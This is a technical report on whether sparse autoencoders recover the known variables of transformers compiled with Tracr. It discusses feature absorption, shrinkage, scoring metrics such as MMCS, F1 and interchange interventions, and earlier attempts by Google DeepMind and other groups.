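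A compiled model is closest to the first experiment, because its one-hot variables always have strength 1 and every token comes with a position. However, an SAE needs more latents to learn every combination in the compiled model than to learn the original features. The toy SAEs needed only four latents for either, because two groups of two features have four combinations. Four tokens and five positions have nine values but 20 combinations, so nine latents are too few to represent each combination separately.

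One could also change the objective. Till proposed penalising cosine similarity between dictionary directions. For the uncompressed token and position data, this would favour the compiler's dictionary, whose directions are all perpendicular, whereas two pair latents that share a token have a cosine of 0.5. But compression makes the true directions overlap, so the penalty would then penalise them too, and two versions of it were unsuccessful in the toy-model experiments. *MetaSAEs* (2026) trains a second, smaller SAE on the directions of the first and penalises directions that the second can rebuild easily. This is meant to discourage the kind of redundancy found in the 20 pair directions, which are sums of nine shared parts.

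### Variables that are active together

Token and position features vary independently, whereas tokens:x and is_x are exact duplicates after the first MLP layer of frac_prevs. Representing them with two latents adds 2 to the L1 term at every x. One latent along their sum adds 1.41 and reconstructs the activations just as well. It also lowers L0 and uses one fewer latent, so narrowing the dictionary strengthens the case for merging them.

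Neither another value of λ nor more data from the same layer would change that. Data from the embedding would help, because is_x is still empty there.

In a compressed model, how much merging two features reduces the sparsity penalty depends on the angle between their directions. If both directions have length 1 and their cosine is c, their sum has length √(2 + 2c). At a cosine of 0.3, this length is 1.61, compared with 1.41 for perpendicular directions, so merging reduces the penalty less. At a cosine of −0.5, the length is 1 and merging halves the penalty. Merging therefore reduces the penalty most for features whose directions compression has pushed apart, provided the features often occur together.

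The constant feature `one` is an extreme case of this. It is 1 on every input, so an SAE with a decoder offset can represent it without increasing L1 or L0. Learning a latent for `one` would therefore not improve the objective, and a test that includes `one` among the features to find will almost certainly record a failure.

Two features can also be nested, meaning that one never occurs without the other. Suppose a program marks letters and, separately, vowels. With the compiler's two latents, the sparsity penalty is 1 on a consonant and 2 on a vowel. An alternative, also with two latents, uses one for letters that are not vowels and another for the sum of the letter and vowel directions. The penalty is still 1 on a consonant but falls to 1.41 on a vowel. A simple encoder can compute the first latent as ReLU(letter − vowel) and the second as √2 · vowel. The first latent looks like a letter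 detector but does not activate on vowels.

This is called feature absorption. In *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* (2024), it appeared when features occurred together and, with a strong enough penalty, even when they did not always occur together. When the features' relative strengths varied, the latent for the general feature sometimes fired weakly rather than not at all. The frac_prevs model has a nested pair of this kind. At every x, the fraction of x's so far is above zero because the current token counts, but it varies from 1/5 to 1. Partial absorption may therefore occur between is_x and frac_prevs, but the toy results are not enough to predict it confidently.

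### Dictionary width, fixed L0 and a small set of inputs

The pair dictionary needs 20 latents, so an SAE with nine cannot represent it. But limiting width protects the compiler's features only if the SAE has no extra latents. Suppose an SAE has the compiler's nine latents and a tenth for the token a at position 1. When that pair occurs, the tenth latent replaces the two old ones, which lowers mean L1 from 2 to 1.97. The latent for a must now stay off at position 1, which its encoder can do by computing ReLU(a − position 1). Each further latent can represent another pair in the same way. Many SAEs have far more latents than researchers think they need, to avoid missing features, and on this kind of data the extra latents make combinations easier to learn.

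A TopK SAE has no L1 term, so its loss does not reward shortening the vectors it builds. With k = 2, all four dictionaries in the table have zero error, so their loss is the same. Unlike an L1 penalty, this loss does not push training away from the compiler's dictionary, but it does not push training towards it either. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the general problem that, without enough constraint on sparsity, infinitely many solutions have a low reconstruction loss but do not recover interpretable features.

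With k = 1, the objective prefers latents that combine token and position. The pair dictionary is still exact, while the compiler's dictionary has to drop either the token or the position and has a squared error of 1. Combinations still have lower error when the SAE is limited to nine latents. Four of the positions can have two latents each, one for "this position with a or b" and one for "this position with c or x", and the fifth can have a single latent that ignores the token. The mean error is then 0.55, against 1 for the compiler's dictionary and 0.75 for the centred one. BatchTopK allows the average number of active latents to be fractional, and at an average of 1.55 the default dictionary is exact while the compiler's has an error of 0.45.

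Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found the same effect in trained SAEs. Their artificial data had 50 correlated features at right angles in 100 dimensions, so there was no superposition, and an average of 11 features were active at a time. BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, the latents mixed correlated features together, which lowered the squared error. The trained SAE had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE they built from the correct features with the same L0. They also proved that, when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum. SAEs with an L0 of 18 mixed features too, though they still learned many of them correctly.

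This is only partly encouraging for compiled models, because success at the correct L0 depends on the data. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's model, feature strengths vary and features can be present or absent in many combinations. A one-hot variable always has exactly one active value, at the same strength, so the offset and the latents can substitute for each other without any error.

It is also unclear what the correct L0 of a compiled model would be. For example, in the final activations of frac_prevs on five-token inputs drawn evenly from the four letters, the compiler's list gives each token one active token feature, one position and the constant `one`. With is_x active at 25% of tokens and frac_prevs at 54%, the average is 3.8 active features per token. If the offset supplies `one` and a single latent covers both tokens:x and is_x, the average falls to 2.5 with no loss of accuracy. Setting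 L0 by counting the compiler's features would therefore give the SAE more active latents than the data require, while setting it at 2.5 would mean accepting in advance that two known features will be missing.

Compiled tasks are also difficult for wide dictionaries because they have very few distinct activations. Gao and colleagues considered a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible activation vector only in the limit of infinite width, but for frac_prevs such a dictionary is quite small. There are four tokens, and at the nth position the fraction can take n values once the token is known. This makes 4 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 60 vectors, or 61 with the one for BOS. A TopK SAE with k = 1 and 61 latents could memorise them all and have no error. Its encoder would choose the stored vector nearest to the input, which a linear map with an offset and a top-1 rule can do. An SAE eight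 times as wide as the model's 14 dimensions has 112 latents, almost twice the number it would need.

A ReLU encoder could not memorise every vector separately. At a given token and position, the vector for a fraction of 2/5 lies on the line between those for 1/5 and 3/5, so a single linear threshold can't separate it from both. An L1 SAE would need some latents with graded activations to represent it exactly. Memorisation would also require more latents if the program were compiled with a larger vocabulary and longer inputs, which is one reason not to rely on the smallest examples when testing SAEs.

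### Numerical variables and shrinkage

The L1 penalty lowers the activations of all latents. This does little harm to a one-hot feature, because a latent at 0.75 instead of 1 still shows which value is present. It does more harm to a numerical variable, whose value is encoded in the size of the activation.

Shrinkage turns a value a into a − λ/2, or into zero if a is below λ/2. With λ = 0.5, the fractions 1/5 and 1/4 in frac_prevs become zero, 1/3 becomes 0.08, 1/2 becomes 0.25 and 1 becomes 0.75. The remaining values keep their order but not their proportions, since the largest is now three times the second largest instead of twice. The smallest non-zero value, 1/5, becomes zero once λ reaches 0.4. In a compressed model, the length of the feature's row multiplies its strength, so a row of length 0.5 lowers that threshold to λ = 0.2.

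Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, derived this shift and looked for its effects in Pythia-70m, a small language model. In every layer but the last, the SAE's reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the activations. When they fine-tuned the decoder without the penalty, weak features needed the largest proportional correction, as the formula predicts. Frequently active features also needed more correction, although the formula does not include frequency. In their account, suppression mainly affects features that are frequent and weak. frac_prevs fits this description reasonably well, since it is above zero at 54% of tokens and often well below 1.

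The shift depends on how the loss is scaled, which makes penalties hard to compare across papers. Wright and Sharkey divide the squared error by the number of dimensions d, so a penalty c produces a shift of cd/2, or about 0.51 with their settings of c = 0.002 and d = 512. Plascencia uses half the squared error, so the shift is λ instead of λ/2. A coefficient taken from a paper on language models needs to be recalculated before it is applied to a 14-dimensional compiled model.

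Even without shrinkage, a numerical variable can be a poor fit for a sparse code. The sorting program sort_unique stores 1/(1 + w), where w is the number of smaller tokens. For a list of five different numbers, the values are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, so a single latent for this variable would be active at every token, with a mean L1 of 0.46. An SAE can instead put the middle value, 1/3, in the offset and use two latents with opposite directions, one for values above 1/3 and one for values below. The reconstruction is still exact, but mean L1 falls to 0.21 and an average of 0.8 latents are active instead of 1. The latent for values above 1/3 points exactly along the compiler's direction, but it is zero for three of the five values.

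*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) introduces Gated SAEs, which reduce the shift by separating the choice of which latents to use from the estimate of their strength. TopK avoids the shift but has its own bias against small values. At the last token of "x a c x", the compiler's dictionary has four latents at strength 1 and frac_prevs at 1/2. If k = 4 and the SAE uses these directions with no offset, it minimizes squared error by dropping frac_prevs, which carries the model's answer. Dropping frac_prevs adds only 0.25 to the error, while dropping any other latent would add 1.

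SAEs could still learn numerical variables. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* studies a small transformer that represents the order of two inputs by the relative strengths of features. SAEs trained on it learned latents whose exact values, not just whether they were active, corresponded to the order. With a small λ or a large k, an SAE could plausibly learn a similarly graded latent for frac_prevs.

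### Shrinking and vanishing through interference

Superposition can shrink features even without a sparsity penalty. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analyse an SAE with no L1 term and no offsets, whose decoder is the transpose of its encoder. If the true directions are the columns of a matrix W, they argue that an optimal SAE has these same directions as its dictionary. The activation of each latent is then the read-out from the pentagon example, followed by ReLU:

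z = ReLU(WᵀWh)

where h holds the true strengths. Even with every direction correct, interference can make the activations wrong.

One of their examples has three features in two dimensions. The first has a dimension to itself, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second. If the true strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the opposed features mostly cancel and the SAE's activations are 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second feature is the strongest, but its activation is lower than the first's, and the third feature isn't detected. In another example, three directions form a triangle, and true strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 produce activations of 0.3, 0 and 0.

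As in the pentagon, the vector in the first example has a sparser explanation that fits it exactly, with strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. No change to the SAE's loss could recover the original strengths without further assumptions about the data.

Their general theorem seems less secure than this example. It holds for a pair of opposite directions, where the reconstruction is exact. But in the triangle, if two features are active at strength 1, their sum has length 1 and the supposedly optimal SAE reconstructs it at length 1/2. Increasing all the weights very slightly would reduce that error and add much less error on inputs with a single feature, so this SAE can't be optimal for the triangle if features sometimes occur together. The theorem also assumes that every pair of directions in a group has the same negative overlap, so it doesn't cover the pentagon, where neighbouring directions overlap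 positively.

The result for very sparse data looks sounder. Cui and colleagues show that the correct dictionary is optimal and recovers the features' strengths when inputs almost never have more than one active feature and no two feature directions have a positive dot product. If there are as many latents as features, this dictionary is also the only optimal one, up to the order of the latents.

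An uncompressed compiled model has no interference, so the penalty causes any shrinkage. In a compressed model, features of different variables can also cancel each other, as in the example. Compressed models also fall outside the conditions for guaranteed recovery. At every x in frac_prevs, the token, its position, is_x and the fraction are all active at once. In Lindner and colleagues' compressed model, the directions for tokens:x and is_x overlap positively.

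## How recovery is scored

After training an SAE on a compiled model, a researcher has two sets of directions, the compiler's and the SAE's, and a record of when each known feature and each latent is active. Several methods can turn these into a recovery score, and they can rank the same dictionaries in opposite orders. The pair dictionary, which has one latent for each of the 20 combinations of a token and a position, is a good example for comparing the methods because it represents both variables exactly but has no latent for either one alone. Calculations with no named source are again original to this report.

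### Comparing directions

The simplest scores use cosine similarity. Conjecture's researchers used mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). For each known feature f_i, they found the latent whose dictionary direction d_j was closest, and then averaged over the N known features:

MMCS = (1/N) Σ_i max_j cos(f_i, d_j)

In the pair dictionary, the latent for "c at position 2" has a cosine of 0.71 with tokens:c and with indices:2. Every other known feature also has a cosine of 0.71 with its closest latents, so the MMCS is 0.71.

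MMCS leaves out any latent that is not the closest to some feature, so a dictionary with the compiler's nine latents and all 20 pair latents gets a perfect 1. The reverse comparison finds the closest known feature for each latent and averages over latents. It gives this dictionary 0.80, but it leaves out features that no latent resembles. A dictionary whose only latent is for the token c scores 1 from latents to features and only 0.11 from features to latents, so it makes sense to report both.

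An average of 0.71 could mean that every feature has a mediocre match, or that 71% have a perfect match and the rest have none. Many researchers therefore count the features whose match exceeds a threshold such as 0.8 or 0.9. When Korznikov and colleagues made all their artificial features equally common, only 3 of 3,200 had a cosine above 0.8 with any latent of a BatchTopK SAE.

Both versions of MMCS also allow one latent to match several features. If an SAE merges tokens:x and is_x into one latent along their sum, that latent has a cosine of 0.71 with each and counts twice. One-to-one matching prevents this by pairing each feature with a different latent so that the total similarity is as high as possible, usually with the Hungarian algorithm. *SynthSAEBench* reports the average similarity of these pairs. When there are fewer latents than features, the average covers only the matched features.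 The benchmark's recommended SAEs have 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, so three quarters of the features would be unmatched even with a perfect score.

The choice between best matches and one-to-one matches often makes little difference. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared SAEs from different training runs and found that the two methods' matched sets had an overlap of 0.978 out of 1. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) traced the remaining differences to latents whose best partner already had a match. This may happen more often in compiled models, since they can contain exact duplicates. It doesn't affect the pair dictionary, which has enough latents to give all nine features separate partners at 0.71.

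All of these scores use the decoder's directions, although the encoder determines when a latent is active. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies a stricter rule when comparing SAEs. Matching by encoder and matching by decoder must independently give a latent the same partner, and both similarities must pass the threshold.

### Comparing activity

One can also score recovery by treating each latent as a detector for a known feature. Precision is the share of the latent's activations that occur when the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent is active. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high.

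The latent for "c at position 2" is active only when the token is c, so its precision for tokens:c is 1. But c occurs at five positions, which makes the recall 0.2 and the F1 0.33. There are four possible tokens, so as a detector of position 2, the latent has a recall of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.4.

These numbers are close to worthless. A latent that is active on every input has a recall of 1 for every feature and a precision equal to the feature's frequency. Its F1 is 0.4 for each token, which is higher than the pair latent's, and 0.33 for each position.

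A latent can have exactly the right direction and still miss some occurrences of its feature. In the earlier example, where the compiler's dictionary has a tenth latent for "a at position 1", the latent for a has a cosine of 1 with tokens:a but is off at position 1, so its recall is 0.8 and its F1 is 0.89.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, applied this kind of score to transformers trained on records of chess and Othello games. They listed properties of the board, such as a knight on f3, took the best F1 that any single latent achieved for each one, and called the average "coverage". *SynthSAEBench* instead averages over latents, each scored on the feature it matches best, so features that no latent matches don't lower the result.

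A low F1 is easier to interpret when compared with the score a supervised method can reach. On the most frequent features in *SynthSAEBench*, logistic regression trained on the correct labels reached a mean F1 of 0.97, while the best SAEs peaked at about 0.88. The activations therefore contained the information, but the SAEs failed to separate some of it.

F1 is less suitable for numerical variables. The variable 1/(1 + w) in sort_unique is never zero, so any latent that is always on would detect its presence perfectly. Correlation between the latent's activation and the variable's value is a better measure, but it can overstate recovery. In the earlier two-latent code for this variable, the latent for values above 1/3 has a correlation of 0.99 with the variable, even though it can't distinguish the other three values.

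### Scoring a whole variable

A program's variable often has several values, and an SAE may represent it with a group of latents instead of one latent per value. A score can test whether the group spans the variable's subspace, meaning that weighted sums of the latents' directions can produce the known directions. For example, no single pair latent has a cosine above 0.71 with tokens:c, but the sum of the five latents for c has a cosine of 0.91.

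This test is meaningless if the group of latents is too large. In a compressed model with eight dimensions, any eight linearly independent directions span the whole space and therefore every variable in it. The number of latents has to be limited, and the group shouldn't also span variables it isn't supposed to represent.

Another option is to test whether one can read the variable's value from the latents with a simple rule. Karvonen and colleagues call their version board reconstruction. On one set of 1,000 games, they find the latents that indicate a property of the board with a precision of at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, they predict that the property is present whenever any of these latents is active, and compute the F1 score of the whole predicted board.

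The pair dictionary gets a perfect result on this score because the token is c exactly when one of the five latents for c is active. The table compares it with the other dictionaries from the token and position example. The cosines are signed, so a latent pointing the opposite way doesn't count as a match.

| Dictionary | MMCS | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler's | 1 | 1 | 1 |
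| Centred | 0.88 | 1 | 1 |
| Pair | 0.71 | 0.37 | 1 |
| Default | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| One latent along the average activation, always on | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0 |

The default dictionary, which stores one token and one position in its offset, scores worse than the pair dictionary on MMCS and reconstruction but much better on coverage. Which dictionary counts as closer to the program depends on whether single latents or recoverable information matters more.

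A dictionary can also score well on reconstruction by memorising activations. A dictionary with one latent for each of the 61 activation vectors in frac_prevs would score perfectly, because each latent occurs with only one token and one position. Testing on new inputs wouldn't reveal the memorisation, since they produce the same 61 vectors. Detecting it would require leaving some of the vectors out of training.

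### Changing the variable inside the model

None of these scores tests whether the model uses a latent the way the program uses the variable. In the later layers of frac_prevs, latents for tokens:x and is_x would be active on the same inputs, but the attention head that computes the fraction reads only is_x. Of the two, only removing is_x at that point changes the answer.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a general version of this point. Activations on ordinary inputs vary only along certain directions, so they don't determine how the model would respond to a change in any other direction. In tests on four pairs of language models and SAEs, predictions from a linear fit to the activations got the sign of the effect of removing a latent right in 17 to 35% of cases. Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure its sensitivity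 directly, were right in 91 to 97%.

The usual intervention score uses interchange interventions, the same kind of swap that InterpBench uses in training. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives an example with addition. Suppose researchers think a model has a variable for carrying the one. The base input is 17 + 25, which requires a carry, and the second input is 30 + 47, which does not. If the program ran on the first sum with the carry from the second, it would answer 32 instead of 42. The experimenter runs the model on the first sum, sets the chosen latents to their values on the second, and checks whether the model also answers 32. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the model and the program agree. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score on all variables means that every possible intervention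 has the same effect on the model and the program.

Compiled models suit this test because the program gives the right answer for any swap, and the model is known to contain the variable, at least before compression. In *MIB*, every method did poorly on the carry variable, possibly because the language models had no such variable.

Whether a dictionary passes can depend on the choice of inputs. Suppose someone tests the token variable of frac_prevs by swapping all 20 pair latents between two inputs at the same position. The swap changes only the token, so the pair dictionary passes every test. But if the latents at the c in "x a c x" are replaced with those from an x at position 0, the swap also changes the position to 0. The attention head then averages over only the first x and the new one, so the model outputs 1 at that place. The program, with only the token changed, gives 2/3. The compiler's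 dictionary also gives 2/3, because its token latents can be swapped without the position latents.

### An audit of direction matches

Bal's *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (July 2026) tested how often a direction match goes with a causal effect. The audit used a toy network that compresses 32 independent features, each absent 95% of the time, into eight dimensions. The network learned to represent 22 of the features well and dropped the other ten.

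Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the compressed activations and audited two of them, a good one with k = 4 and a deliberately poor one with k = 13. A feature counted as recovered if its nearest latent had a cosine of at least 0.90, ignoring the sign. Each matched latent then went through three tests:

1. Is it ever active on 500 samples in which only that feature is present?
2. When it is set to zero, how much does the feature's output fall, compared with the average change in the other outputs?
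3. When it is forced on in the feature's absence, does the feature's output rise?

In the final run, the good SAE recovered all 22 features, but two of the matched latents were never active when their feature was present. The poor SAE recovered 18, and three of its matched latents had the same problem. These five matches had cosines between 0.986 and 0.9998, so a stricter cosine threshold would hardly have helped.

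In all five cases, the network had stored two features in almost exactly opposite directions, and the SAE had learned one latent for the line they share. Ignoring the sign made that latent a match for both features, but ReLU let it activate for only one. In one case, removing the latent had no effect on the second feature, but pushing the latent to a negative value raised that feature's output strongly and specifically.

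Bal treats this as a weakness of direction matching in general, but a signed cosine would have rejected all five matches. SAE latents can't be negative, which is a good reason to use the sign. Korznikov and colleagues use it, while *SynthSAEBench* ignores it.

The audit's abstract also reports, more alarmingly, that up to 77% of features passing the bar in the poor SAE were inert, but this appears to be a mistake. The 77% comes from an earlier run, in which 17 of all 22 matched pairs were inert, whether or not they had passed. Bal names only one of the 17 as having passed. SAEs with k = 13 recovered only 11% of the features on average in that run, while the same configuration recovered 82% in the final run. Bal attributes the changed counts to new code, which made training converge to different weights, but the earlier spread across random seeds was only about six percentage points, so the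 jump deserves more explanation.

The audit has one author, its main results come from toy models, and the final run used one seed per SAE. A trial on a public SAE for GPT-2 found one inert latent among seven matches, too few to estimate a rate. Still, checking whether a matched latent ever activates takes almost no computation and would catch failures that decoder cosines cannot show.

Anyone who applies the audit to compiled models should change the first test so that its samples are complete inputs to the program. A token presented without a position would leave every pair latent at zero, so these latents would look inert even though each is active on every real input it represents.

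### Which known features count

The same dictionary can get very different scores depending on the list of features. For example, an SAE trained on the final activations of the uncompressed frac_prevs model might have a perfect latent for ten of the 14 known features, merge tokens:x and is_x into one latent, put the constant `one` in its offset, and have no latent for the padding token, which never occurs. With a threshold of 0.9, it would recover 10 of 14 features, or 71%. Leaving out the constant and the padding token would make it 10 of 12, or 83%. Also counting tokens:x and is_x as one feature, with the sum of their directions as its direction, would make it 11 of 11.

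The last figure seems fairest for an SAE trained only on this layer, where the duplicates are indistinguishable. The full list is reasonable for testing whether someone could reconstruct the program from the SAE. Either way, researchers should settle the list before training, or they can easily excuse whatever the SAE misses.

After compression, the list of known features can include some that the network has dropped. A row of W can shrink almost to zero and still have a direction, and since cosine similarity ignores length, a latent can match it by accident. This appears to have happened in Bal's results. The good SAE matched 24 of the 32 features, including two dropped ones, and the poor SAE matched three dropped ones. Setting a minimum length for a known direction would prevent such matches.

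### Chance levels and baselines

Compiled models are small, and in few dimensions random directions can look like good matches. In three dimensions, the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The expected best cosine among 32 random directions is therefore 1 − 2/33, or about 0.94, and the expected best absolute cosine is 0.97.

The chance level falls as the number of dimensions grows, even if the dictionary grows too. For 64 random directions in eight dimensions, the median best cosine is about 0.74, which is higher than the 0.71 of a pair latent. It is about 0.63 for 112 directions in 14 dimensions and 0.34 for 3,200 in 100 dimensions, the size of Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. A cosine of 0.7 would be strong evidence of learning on data of that size but almost no evidence in a compressed frac_prevs model.

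Even with a threshold of 0.90, random directions would recover about 11% of features in Bal's setting, which has 128 latents in eight dimensions and ignores sign. The poor SAEs in the original runs also recovered about 11% on average.

A score therefore has to beat that of a random dictionary of the same width and, only after compression, that of the raw coordinates. The compressed model's behaviour depends only on WWᵀ, which doesn't change when the compressed space is rotated, so the training loss does nothing to align features with the coordinates.

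PCA is a strong baseline on the token and position data. Each direction of variation in the token has a variance of 1/4, and each one in the position has a variance of 1/5. The first three principal components therefore span exactly the variation in the token, and the next four span the variation in the position. This separates the two variables perfectly, but PCA would mix them if they had the same number of values, and its individual components need not correspond to individual values. An SAE that finds these subspaces but not the individual values does no better than PCA, which is a much simpler method.

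The same baselines apply to interventions. *MIB* trained masks to select the coordinates, principal components or SAE latents that best carried a variable. One of its tasks used multiple-choice science questions to test the variable for the answer in Gemma-2, a Google language model. Averaged over layers, accuracy was 82% for raw coordinates, 78% for principal components and 70% for SAE latents. Swapping the whole activation vector averaged 63% but reached 100% in the best layer, so a high score in one layer can simply mean that the swap moved everything.

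An intervention also needs a random control of the same size, since any large enough intervention may change the output. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) used such a control on 15 SAEs trained on a model of astronomical data. All 15 beat the control, but the differences between random seeds were larger than the effect under study, so a result from a single seed would have been weak evidence. SAEs for compiled models are small enough that training several seeds should take very little compute.

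## Tests of sparse autoencoders on compiled transformers

At least three groups have trained SAEs on models compiled with Tracr, but none published a score for how well the SAEs recovered a program's variables. Google DeepMind abandoned the idea because of problems with compression. Two researchers at the Australian National University used SAEs to find which attention heads were active, and a group led from the University of Amsterdam used them to measure superposition. As before, calculations with no named source are original to this report.

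### Google DeepMind's attempt

In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a collection of short research notes, *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*. Lewis Smith (2024) wrote the one on toy models. The team wanted to learn how to train SAEs better and measure their quality. Both are hard to study on language models, where experiments are slow and nobody knows the true features.

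They began with the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, which represent more artificial features than they have dimensions. SAEs usually recovered the feature directions perfectly without resampling, which restarts latents that have stopped activating. SAEs on language models often depend on this technique. Recovery became harder when there were many features per dimension, and some configurations then needed resampling to reach a high MMCS, but Smith is unsure how meaningful this is.

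When the team varied the SAE's width and sparsity penalty, they also saw a sudden change as it reached the true number of features. Smith points to earlier work at Conjecture for an example. The team has never seen such a clean change in a language model. Researchers can therefore use the change to choose an SAE's settings on a toy network but not on a language model, so good results on toy networks may be partly due to better settings. In its summary of the notes, Google DeepMind concludes that these networks are too simple to be an interesting stand-in for language models.

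Features in the toy networks also have no meaning, so if an SAE misses feature 17, there is nothing more to find out about it. Tracr attracted the team because they could look up a missing variable in the program and think about why the SAE missed it. Smith considers an uncompressed Tracr model useful only as a sanity check, since it has no superposition. The team therefore turned to compression and ran into several problems.

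One question was how much freedom to allow. Lindner and colleagues use the same compression matrix throughout the model, which Smith finds a bit artificial. But if each layer had its own learned matrices, one for reading from the residual stream and one for writing to it, the model could run a different program without any change to the weights that Tracr wrote. In frac_prevs, for example, the reading matrix could feed tokens:a into the input meant for tokens:x, so that the first MLP layer marked the a's, and the writing matrix could put those marks anywhere. Smith argues that a fixed layer between two trainable matrices is at least as expressive as an ordinary MLP layer. That is too strong for the two layers of frac_prevs that do nothing, since they output zero whatever they receive, but the concern is reasonable for the other two.

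The rigid version also had a problem. In programs whose answer is a category, the compression matrix often had one singular value much larger than the others, meaning that it stretched the activations far more along one direction than along any other. Nothing in the original program explains this. Smith guesses that training lowered the loss by making the outputs larger. Suppose there are five possible answers and the model outputs 1 for the correct one and 0 for the rest. A softmax turns this into a probability of only 0.40 for the correct answer, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.90. If the model multiplies all its outputs by three, the probability rises to 0.83 and the loss falls to 0.18. Training can therefore lower the loss by departing from the program even when the answer is already right. It's less clear why only one singular value should grow, because stretching a single direction can't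 by itself make the model more confident of all five answers.

The team also found it surprisingly hard to get an interesting amount of superposition while keeping the model accurate. Tracr's residual streams contain a lot that compression can remove without creating superposition, such as position information the program doesn't need. When the team inspected compressed frac_prevs models by hand, they were not convinced that the models still followed the program. Smith adds that the models can't be following it exactly, because their answers are imperfect, unlike the program's.

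That last argument is inconclusive, because a compressed model that carried out every step of the program with a little interference would also produce slightly wrong fractions. Imperfect answers show that something in the residual stream has changed, but the change could be a small error in every variable or a new encoding of one variable, as in sort_unique. In the first case, the compiler's list of features is still nearly right, and one could use it to score an SAE.

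Smith describes the work as a negative result, published partly to save others the effort, though he doesn't think the problems are necessarily insurmountable. The team gave up on compression and left testing SAEs on uncompressed Tracr models for later, as a low priority. To study known mechanisms in superposition, they would probably train ordinary models on the same small tasks. They also suggested using models that play Othello, as Karvonen and colleagues did later that year.

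According to the summary, the team tried training SAEs on compressed Tracr models, but neither post reports what those SAEs learned, whether as MMCS, F1 or a list of recovered variables. The team got stuck earlier, on making a compressed model worth testing SAEs on, so the work is not evidence that SAEs fail on compiled models.

### Finding the active attention heads

O'Neill and Bui (2024) got a perfect score on compiled models in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, but their aim was to find a fast way to identify which attention heads a language model uses for a particular task.

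Their method works as follows:

1. They collect "positive" examples, on which the model can do the task, and similar "negative" examples, altered so that there is no correct answer.
2. They train an SAE on the outputs of all the attention heads for a few of these examples.
3. For each head and example, they keep only the number of the most active latent, which they call a code.
4. They count how many of a head's codes appear on positive examples and never on negative ones. A head with many such codes is probably part of the mechanism for the task.

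Most of O'Neill and Bui's experiments use trained language models, where the reference answer comes from other researchers' manual analysis. Compiled models allow a cleaner check because their weights show which parts of each head do anything. O'Neill and Bui compiled four programs with Tracr: one reverses a list, one computes frac_prevs, one sorts a list, and one sorts a list by how often each token occurs. They generated 250 random inputs for each program as positive examples.

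A compiled model runs its program on every input, which made negative examples a problem, so O'Neill and Bui created them by altering the activations directly. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector at each position. The queries and keys determine where the head attends, and the values are the information it passes on. O'Neill and Bui added random noise to a vector if its weight matrix contained only zeros, and otherwise set the vector to zero. They then trained the SAE on ten examples and counted codes on all 500.

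The count separated used from unused components perfectly in all four programs, with a ROC AUC of 1.0. ROC AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen used component ranks above a randomly chosen unused one, so guessing would give 0.5. On three tasks in trained models, the method scored between about 0.82 and 0.95 for individual heads.

O'Neill and Bui acknowledge that the compiled version is relatively simple because they corrupted the activations directly. It doesn't require an SAE, since a matrix of zeros produces a zero vector on every normal input, and checking which vectors are ever non-zero would give the same perfect score. On trained models, they compared the SAE with a method that used only the average difference between head outputs on positive and negative examples. With about 500 examples, this method scored roughly 0.80 to 0.85 on two of the tasks, close to the SAE's scores.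 They report no such comparison for Tracr.

Even a harder version of this test would only locate components. In frac_prevs, the method can identify the head that computes the average, but its result would be the same if that head averaged something else. The method also excludes the MLP layer that writes is_x. The codes could in principle be compared with the program's variables, but O'Neill and Bui leave the interpretation of codes to future work.

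Counting codes can favour the less faithful of two dictionaries. Suppose a head writes a fraction along a single direction. An SAE with one latent for that direction, whose activation varies with the fraction, produces the same code for every non-zero fraction. A less faithful SAE that splits the range among several latents produces several codes, which makes the head look more important.

In one of O'Neill and Bui's experiments on GPT-2, an SAE helped find the right heads without clearly representing the task's main variable. The task was to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, so the correct answers depend on the last two digits of the starting year. The SAE's activations separated the centuries almost perfectly but reflected the last two digits much less clearly, and O'Neill and Bui could not explain why. Their method still reached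 an AUC of about 0.82 in finding the heads for this task.

### Counting latents in compressed models

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, came closest to the experiment Google DeepMind had planned. They trained SAEs on both compressed and uncompressed Tracr models and reported results for each. However, they used the SAEs to measure how much superposition a network contains, not to test whether the SAEs were right.

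Their measure starts from each latent's share of the total activation over a dataset. If latent i has the share p_i, the effective number of features is

F = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

which is the exponential of the entropy of the shares. Ten equally active latents give F = 10. If one of the ten accounts for nearly all the activation, F is close to 1. Bereska and colleagues divide F by the number of dimensions N and treat a ratio above 1 as superposition. On toy networks with known features, the ratio calculated from SAEs had a correlation of 0.94 with the ratio calculated directly from the network's weights, so the measure can pick up superposition where it exists.

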